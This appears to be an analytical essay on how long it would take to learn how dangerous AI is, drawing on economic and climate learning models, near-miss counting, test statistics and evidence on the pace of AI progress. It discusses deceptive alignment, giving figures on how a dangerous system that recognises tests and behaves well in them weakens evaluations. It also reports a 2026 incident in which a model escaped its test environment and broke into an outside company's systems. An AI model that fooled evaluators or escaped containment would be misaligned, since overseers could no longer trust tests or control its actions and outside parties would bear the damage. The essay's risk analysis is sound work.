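In the model, the planner learns little from a short pause. A 2023 open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Six uneventful months would lower the planner's probability from 20% to 19.6%. However, the letter proposed that laboratories use the time to write safety protocols, and the model doesn't include any way to make AI safer.

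### Learning that requires use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can learn about a technology's harms without using it, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before it spreads. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it suits products such as drugs better than technologies whose effects depend on how people react. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

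His model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses x, the share of the economy that uses AI. Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, she finds out before the second period with probability x, so she learns nothing unless some of the economy uses AI.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and the second period has a weight δ of 0.9. A planner who cannot learn uses AI only if she thinks the probability of harm is below 25%. If she can learn and can also stop using AI later, immediate full use is worthwhile as long as that probability is below

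(1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

which is 39% here. Between 25% and 39% she expects to lose in the first period, but she accepts the loss because AI will be valuable in the second if it proves harmless. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 61%, but its own proof leads to the plus sign.)

Learning can have the opposite effect if the planner cannot reduce her use of AI later. Early use then traps part of the economy as well as producing evidence, and the evidence helps only the part that she has not yet committed. Its value is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is highest when half the economy uses AI and zero when all of it does. A planner who thinks AI is probably worthwhile would adopt it everywhere if she could not learn. If she can learn, she holds back part of the economy once her probability of harm exceeds

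b/((1 + δ)d − δb),

or about 15% in the example.

| Probability that AI is harmful | First-period use without learning | With learning, if she can stop later | With learning, if she cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, learning makes an optimist more cautious and a mild pessimist bolder. Under Gans's formula, the pessimist experiments up to a probability of 33%, but that limit is too high because the formula omits the comparison with never using AI. At 30%, even the best partial use loses about 0.07 on average, while never using AI loses nothing. The correct limit in this example is about 29%.

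The case for speed therefore depends mostly on whether society can reverse its use of AI. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans expected AI's unintended consequences to be difficult to reverse. He recommended running more small-scale experiments without pausing development. This approach resembles the partial use in the last column.

Gans also makes the generous assumption that one period of full use is enough to reveal how harmful AI is. In Kelly and Kolstad's model, by contrast, the weather limits how much the planner learns each year. Gans does not say how long a period lasts, so his model gives no learning time in years.

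### Testing on a few people first

Guerreiro and colleagues look for a cheaper way to get the evidence. A developer can give an algorithm to a limited group of users in the first period, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. If n people take part in this beta test, the probability that it produces useful information is

(n/κ)^a,

where κ is the number of people needed for certainty and a is between zero and one. The modellers choose this form, and the value of a matters a great deal. A test with 1% of the people needed for certainty has a 10% chance of producing information if a is 0.5, and a 63% chance if a is 0.1.

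Under this formula, the first few testers provide the most information per person, so even a planner who expects an algorithm to do more harm than good will test it on somebody. She tests it on more people when the information is likely to improve her later decision, and on fewer when she expects each extra test to do more harm. The model assumes that testing has no fixed cost. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with such a cost, some algorithms would be neither tested nor released.

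The test also leaves some uncertainty, because the short-run harm differs from the long-run harm by a random amount. Participants can weigh their own risk, but people outside the test bear part of the external harm without having agreed to it.

Testing is valuable only because the developer can withdraw the algorithm. The preprint models an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Information that arrives in the second period is then worthless, and the planner either releases the algorithm to everyone immediately or does not release it at all.

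Developers in the model are more optimistic than the rest of society and bear only part of the harm, so without regulation they test on too many people and release too much. The 2026 version recommends that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm needs a test, and then use the result to approve or reject it. The 2023 version found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own, and recommended combining compulsory testing with liability for damage. Both recommendations depend on tests being informative enough to guide the decision. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a time-varying limit on the number of users when the regulator does not know how quickly a developer learns.

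Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the idea that firms would deliberately restrict a release, people found it implausible. They now point to Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This example shows that developers will sometimes limit a release, but not how much they learn from it.

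None of the three models uses data to estimate how long it would take to learn how dangerous AI is. Work on how fast to proceed continues in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which both cite Acemoglu and Lensman as well as Gans.

### Whether the evidence would come in time

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn." The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more fully for learning through use in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

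"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organisations will not give an AI system important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory. People would therefore discover dangerous systems while the stakes were still small. Self-driving cars fit this account fairly well. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, and losing its licence was a large part of why it fell behind.

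Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, which fit it much less well. Billions of people have used recommendation algorithms, yet research on the harm remains inconclusive and contested, partly because social problems are hard to trace to a particular product. This is evidence against Gans's assumption that full use reveals the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid, though in 2025 they saw no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. They exclude military AI from the argument.

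People who expect the decisive evidence to come too late worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests and turns harmful once it has enough power. If a dangerous system and a safe one behave identically in a test, good behaviour is no evidence of safety, and more tests do not help. This makes the problem more serious than noise, which more data can overcome. Small trials would not protect anyone either, because a deceptive system would pass them.

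Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Researchers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and better AI also improves detection. They note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Those cases show that detection can work, but not how much deception researchers have missed.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk. By this they mean the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. But astronomers could use known laws of motion to calculate how much each observation would narrow the range of possible paths. Nobody has an equivalent method for AI, and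 Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a meaningful basis. If they are right, the 20% in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is as arbitrary as its λ.

Slow adoption offers less protection against deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's dangers are unusual because they can emerge before even the developers know of them. Their answer is resilience, meaning better defences for hospitals, power grids and other targets. They expect these defences to help wherever an attack comes from, so a government can start building them before it knows how large the risk is.

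They also estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, testing is valuable because a regulator can take a company's algorithm off the market afterwards. Such a short lag makes withdrawal less effective, because if the test takes longer than a few months, other people may already have a model that can do the same things.

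Tests can also cause harm. Scientific American reported that an OpenAI test in 2026 reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The disclosed damage was limited, so the incident partly supports the optimists, since a fairly small failure exposed the problem. But some of the damage fell on an outside company, and a former Meta security researcher told the magazine that models had become powerful enough for failed tests to affect real systems.

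The disagreement is largely about whether small harms will come before large ones. Learning through use works best for harms that are frequent, easy to trace and possible to stop, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and worst for dangers that stay hidden in tests or that nobody can reverse. In the economic models, the order of harms is an assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the first bad news is the disaster itself, whereas in the models of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues, the planner can learn about the harm from a small trial.

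## What a learning-time model of AI risk would have to assume

To calculate a learning time for AI, as Kelly and Tan did for climate, a modeller would have to assume the order of harms and would also need a substitute for each ingredient of the climate models.

| Ingredient | In the climate models | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed unknown | ECS, the same every year | The yearly probability of a catastrophe, which changes with new systems and safeguards |
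| Yearly signal | Global temperature | Years without a catastrophe, near-misses, test results |
| Known noise | About 0.11 °C of weather, estimated from a long record | How often a dangerous system would pass a test, with no long record to estimate it from |
| Trusted equation | The planet's heat budget | None that turns incidents or test scores into a probability of catastrophe |
| Stopping criterion | ECS to within 5%, or very high values rejected | The highest risk that society will tolerate |

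Somebody has to choose that highest risk. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026. They warned that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers stay within their own limits.

The calculations below use round numbers to illustrate which assumptions determine how long learning takes, not to estimate how dangerous AI is.

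### Years without a catastrophe

The simplest signal is that no catastrophe has happened yet. Suppose every year carries the same unknown probability p of an AI catastrophe, independently of other years. The probability of n years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. To reject an annual risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the planner needs 299 such years, because 0.99^n first falls below 0.05 at n = 299.

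| Yearly risk to rule out | Quiet years needed | Chance of a catastrophe within a century at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 10% |

A limit of 1% a year on the risk of catastrophe still allows one to be more likely than not within a century. Confirming that the risk is below a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as long. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above 53%.

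A Bayesian who starts by treating all values of p as equally likely needs almost exactly the same 299 years. A common alternative prior puts more weight on values near zero and one, which shortens the wait to about 190 years. Other priors can eliminate the wait, as a climate model with the same kind of evidence shows.

Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, study a planner who knows how much the planet will warm but not whether the warming will ever do severe economic damage. Either it never will, or the damage will start with a fixed probability λ in each decade until it arrives. If her initial probability of eventual damage is µ, then after t quiet decades it is

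µ(1 − λ)^t / (µ(1 − λ)^t + 1 − µ).

Drawing on earlier studies of climate tipping points, Gerlagh and Liski set µ at 80% and λ at 8%. After a century without damage, the planner still thinks that eventual damage is 64% likely. By the same formula, she would need about 520 years without damage to lower that probability to 5%. She learns slowly because even if damage were certain to come, it would take about 130 years on average, so a century without it is not very surprising. The earlier studies imply values of λ between 2% and 10%, and Gerlagh and Liski chose a fairly high one to make it easier for the planner to become optimistic.

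Yet this planner would meet the 1% criterion before observing a single year, because she considers only two hypotheses, which imply yearly risks of zero and about 0.8%. The prior alone can therefore determine whether it takes three centuries or no time to establish that a risk is below 1% a year.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI has the same two-hypothesis form. Its rate λ is 5% a year, which makes one decade without an event as informative as six such decades in Gerlagh and Liski's model.

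Growing confidence doesn't necessarily justify looser policy, because the stakes can grow faster than the probability of damage falls. In Gerlagh and Liski's model, the best carbon price is proportional to both the planner's probability of damage and the size of the economy. Over a century without damage, that probability falls by about a fifth, while the world economy grows five- to sevenfold in the US government scenarios they cite. The price starts to decline only after nearly 200 years without damage. An earlier draft, *No News is Good News in Climate Change?* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2013), also concluded that optimism about the climate comes slowly.

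They also consider a case that seems closer to AI, in which severe damage can begin only once warming passes a threshold, such as 1 or 2 °C. Years without severe damage provide no evidence while warming is below the threshold, so the planner's probability stays at 80% however many of them she observes. Meanwhile, the best carbon price rises faster than the economy because warming is approaching the threshold.

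If an AI catastrophe requires abilities that no system has yet had, the years without one so far are like the years below the threshold. The planner could start counting quiet years as evidence only when such a system exists. Even then, people may have set off the damage before it becomes visible, as Gerlagh and Liski point out. If an AI system's harm took five years to appear, the planner would learn almost nothing from the latest five quiet years about the systems that developers released during them.

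### Whether survivors can trust a quiet record

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from their own past will therefore underestimate it. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, although it lists AI among the human-made risks.

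In their simplest model, a disaster strikes during some past period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a disaster is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, that share is 9%. Observers who took it as the risk would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. If nobody can survive the disaster, all observers will find no such disaster in their past, however high the risk was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of such risks.

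Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that deadly disasters are rare, because long survival is more likely if they are. He argues that this effect cancels the bias.

Suppose, for example, that people survive one eruption in ten, and that a planner finds one eruption in a record of eleven periods. She considers whether eruptions occur in half of all periods or in one of every eleven. If she takes her survival for granted, the record favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, because at that rate survivors typically find one eruption in eleven periods. But survival through all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate, which matches the frequency in her record, by about 70 to 1.

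The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that the bias appears only for a very specific choice of reference class, the group of observers among whom a person counts herself as typical. It points out that Bostrom, one of the three people who proposed the bias, had argued in his book *Anthropic Bias* that people should rely on such reasoning only if it holds up reasonably well under different choices of reference class.

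Thomas seems to be right, because a planner who could not have observed her own extinction can still ask how likely her survival was under each hypothesis. The dispute matters little for AI, though. If the bias exists, 299 quiet years would not be enough to rule out a 1% risk of extinction, but we have no such record for AI. The bias is also small for disasters that most people survive. In the simple model with Q at 90%, observers would estimate a 50% risk at 47%.

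### Counting near-misses

Catastrophes are too rare to learn from quickly, so the planner might count near-misses. Suppose she knows that 100 near-misses occur for every catastrophe. A catastrophe risk of 1% a year then implies about one near-miss a year, and she could reject that risk with 95% confidence after three years without a near-miss, rather than 300 years without a catastrophe.

She needs three years if no near-miss happens, 4.7 years if one does, and 17 if ten do. If near-misses keep happening once a year or more, the risk is at least 1%, so she can never show that it is lower.

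If she doesn't know the ratio, counting helps much less. Suppose near-misses happen once a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 10% if one near-miss in ten turns into a catastrophe, and 0.1% if one in a thousand does. A longer count gives her a better estimate of how often near-misses happen, but she needs to know what fraction of them end in catastrophe. To show that this fraction is below one in 100, she would need 299 near-misses without a catastrophe, which would take 299 years at one a year.

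Near-misses therefore shorten the learning time only if the planner knows the ratio from another source. Engineers might work it out by tracing what else would have had to go wrong each time. Otherwise she faces a version of Leach's problem, in which she has to estimate two unknowns from data that are mostly about one of them.

She also has to decide what to count. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI and hacking, the AI model found previously unknown security flaws and escaped from its test environment before breaking in. Whether this was a near-miss depends on the definition:

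| Definition of a near-miss | Does the incident count? |
|---|---|
| An AI system escapes from a test environment | Yes |
| An AI system breaks into an outside organisation | Yes |
| One more failure would have led to a catastrophe | Unclear, since the disclosed damage was limited |

A looser definition of a near-miss means more near-misses for each catastrophe. Suppose ten AI systems a year escape from test environments. If one escape in 100 led to a catastrophe, the risk would be 10% a year, but if only one in 10,000 did, it would be 0.1%. A planner who counts escapes but uses a ratio meant for the narrowest definition would overestimate the risk. Using the narrowest definition for the count as well would avoid this error, but there might then be no near-misses to count.

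The number of near-misses also depends on how many tests developers run, how well they contain those tests and how much they disclose. More testing could produce more escapes even if the danger outside the laboratory did not increase.

People also respond to near-misses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a 77% rise in the weeks of work its researchers spent on safety and alignment between January and September 2026, and growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the incident. If that work makes another incident less likely, the earlier count overstates the remaining risk. The climate models did not have to deal with this problem because a thermometer reading has no effect on climate sensitivity.

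### Many weak tests

Gerlagh and Liski thought it unnatural to assume that research alone could reliably reveal climate damages before anyone had experienced them. AI developers have an advantage because they can test a system before they release it. How much they learn depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a safe system is to pass a test than a dangerous one.

Suppose the planner starts with a 10% probability that a system is dangerous and wants to reduce it to 0.1%. Her odds have to fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 999, a factor of 111. Each pass divides the odds by the likelihood ratio, so the number of passes she needs is

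ln(111)/ln(likelihood ratio).

| Likelihood ratio | Independent passes needed |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 474 |
| 1.05 | 97 |
| 1.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 |

A likelihood ratio of 1.05 corresponds to a test that every safe system passes and that about 95% of dangerous ones also pass. Passing one such test is weak evidence of safety, but passing 97 of them could in principle settle whether a system is safe.

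A test that seems strong can become this weak if a dangerous system recognises it. Suppose a test catches a dangerous system half the time, which gives a ratio of 2. If the system recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it passes 95% of the time. The ratio then falls to 1.05, and the number of tests needed rises from 7 to 92.

Learning also takes longer when safe systems make mistakes. If safe systems pass 84% of the time and dangerous ones 80%, a pass is still 1.05 times as likely from a safe system. But safe systems now fail some tests, and each failure raises the planner's odds of danger by a quarter. She would then need about 890 tests on average.

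All these numbers depend on each result adding independent evidence. If there is instead a 5% chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets any dangerous system through, a dangerous system has at least a 5% chance of passing everything. Even an unlimited number of passes can then lower the planner's odds of danger by a factor of at most 20, so her probability of danger never falls below about 0.55%. It can reach 0.1% only if she puts the chance of a shared flaw below 0.9%. If she puts that chance at 0.5%, she needs about 113 tests to get there.

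According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI found a mistake in the router settings of Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to see whether AI models could break in. The mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. More runs on the same network would not average out that advantage, because every run would have it.

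A planner can also be wrong about the likelihood ratio, which corresponds to weather noise in the climate models. If she believes it is 1.05 and it is really 1.01, then after 97 passes she will have lowered the probability of danger to 0.1%, when the same results justify lowering it only to 4%. To measure the ratio, researchers would have to try the test on systems that they already know are dangerous and that resemble the ones they are worried about.

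Outside testers may not have time for a hundred different tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and used five tasks. METR studied the model's ability to speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. At five tasks per release, collecting 97 results would take about twenty releases, and by then the planner would be testing very different systems.

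### A system that keeps changing

Climate sensitivity stays constant in the learning models, so old data remain useful. The danger from AI may change with each new system. The simplest way to represent this is to let the unknown quantity move each year by a random step with variance q. The planner then takes one reading of it, with noise variance r. If her variance was V after last year's reading, it is V + q before this year's, and Bayes' rule reduces it to

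V' = (V + q)r/(V + q + r).

Learning stops when the reading removes exactly as much uncertainty as the year's change has added. Setting V' equal to V gives V² + qV − qr = 0, so the variance settles at

V = (−q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

If a planner's variance starts above this value, it approaches the value but never falls below it. With r = 1 and q = 0.25, the value is 0.39. The table shows the variance for a planner who starts with no prior information.

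| Readings so far | Variance if the quantity is fixed | Variance if it drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

A century of readings of the drifting quantity gives about as much information as two and a half readings of a fixed one. If the planner's criterion requires a variance of 0.3, her learning time is infinite.

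More frequent measurements improve her estimate of the present. With 100 independent readings a year, r falls to 0.01 and her variance settles at about 0.01. But her forecast for next year must still allow for a new step, so its variance cannot fall below 0.25. The hundredfold increase in data lowers it only from 0.64 to 0.26. A policy that has to be in place before the next system arrives depends more on the forecast than on the latest measurement.

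A random step is a crude description of AI progress. If developers knew in advance how a new system would differ from the old one, the planner could allow for the change and q would be smaller. The Zero Energy results suggest that such differences are hard to predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, so tests of the older model alone would have been a poor guide to what the newer ones could do. AISI had also not seen a model do original security research in its earlier simulated networks.

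OpenAI's internal figures show a more gradual change. Its estimate of how often AI agents complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. These figures measure ability rather than danger, but even for ability, a modeller would have trouble finding a single fixed number.

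### How much time there is

The planner can compare her learning time for climate with the decades over which greenhouse gases accumulate, but for AI she has to compare it with the speed at which new systems replace those she has studied. METR tracks this by the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete, measured in human working time. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time of this length since 2024 at 89 days. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the doubling time for METR's measure as about four months, which is the figure used in the table.

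| Evidence | Learning time | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet years, to rule out a 1% yearly risk | 299 years | about 900 |
| No near-misses, with a known ratio of 100 | 3 years | 9 |
| 97 weak tests, one a week | 1.9 years | 5 to 6 |
| 97 weak tests, all within two weeks | 2 weeks | about 0.1 |

The quiet-years calculation covers a period far too long for AI to stay the same, as the unrealistic figure of 900 doublings shows. Even nine doublings would mean tasks about 500 times as long, so evidence from the first year might be of little use for judging the systems of the third. Only the rapid tests finish while the system they test is still recent.

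More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential data and interviews. According to Infobae's summary in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but this estimate is very uncertain.

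Faster progress makes learning harder even if each reading is just as accurate. If the quantity in the previous calculation takes two random steps a year instead of one, q doubles to 0.5 and the planner's variance settles at 0.50 instead of 0.39. She would need about 44% more readings each year to keep it at 0.39.

Some of this speed may not carry over to real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart implies, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart predicted. METR acknowledges that its estimate for Anthropic relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Naam's objection is a good reason not to treat the doublings as a measure of danger. It also means that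 the planner has no reliable equation relating test scores to useful work, and it would be even harder to find one relating them to catastrophe.

Outside planners may not see evidence of AI progress in time to use it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. AISI warned in its November letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A delay of four months would put an outside planner one doubling behind.

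*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements. Good tests also take a long time to make. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). At five months each, 97 independent tests would take one team about 40 years, although 40 teams could finish them in about a year.

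AI systems don't yet seem able to design the tests themselves, though they might eventually. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

### Experiments on copies

AI is much easier to experiment on than climate because developers can copy a system, run thousands of copies at once and reset them afterwards, while climate scientists have only one planet and must wait for its ocean to warm. If 3,600 copies run for a month without causing serious harm, they provide 300 system-years of evidence, so the quiet-years calculation takes a month instead of three centuries.

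The 300 system-years limit the risk from each copy, but society cares about the total. If 1,000 copies are in use and the total risk has to stay below 1% a year, the risk from each copy must be below 0.001% a year. The planner would then need about 300,000 system-years without serious harm. Identical copies also share flaws, so they may all behave well in the test and then fail together in the same unfamiliar situation.

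Developers could save more time by simulating the dangerous situation. Suppose a system gets a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm once in 1,000 years of ordinary use. Watching it work normally would reveal almost nothing about whether it would take that opportunity, but a developer could present 300 copies with a convincing imitation. If none of them took it, the developer could be 95% confident that the system takes such an opportunity less than 1% of the time, provided it did not recognise the imitation. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and a developer with enough computers could finish most of them within a day or two.

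To turn the result into a yearly risk, the planner would still need to know how often real opportunities arise and whether the imitation covered the dangerous ones. For harms that depend on how people respond to AI, she would also need evidence from actual use, as in Gans's model, and that evidence would arrive no faster than society changes.
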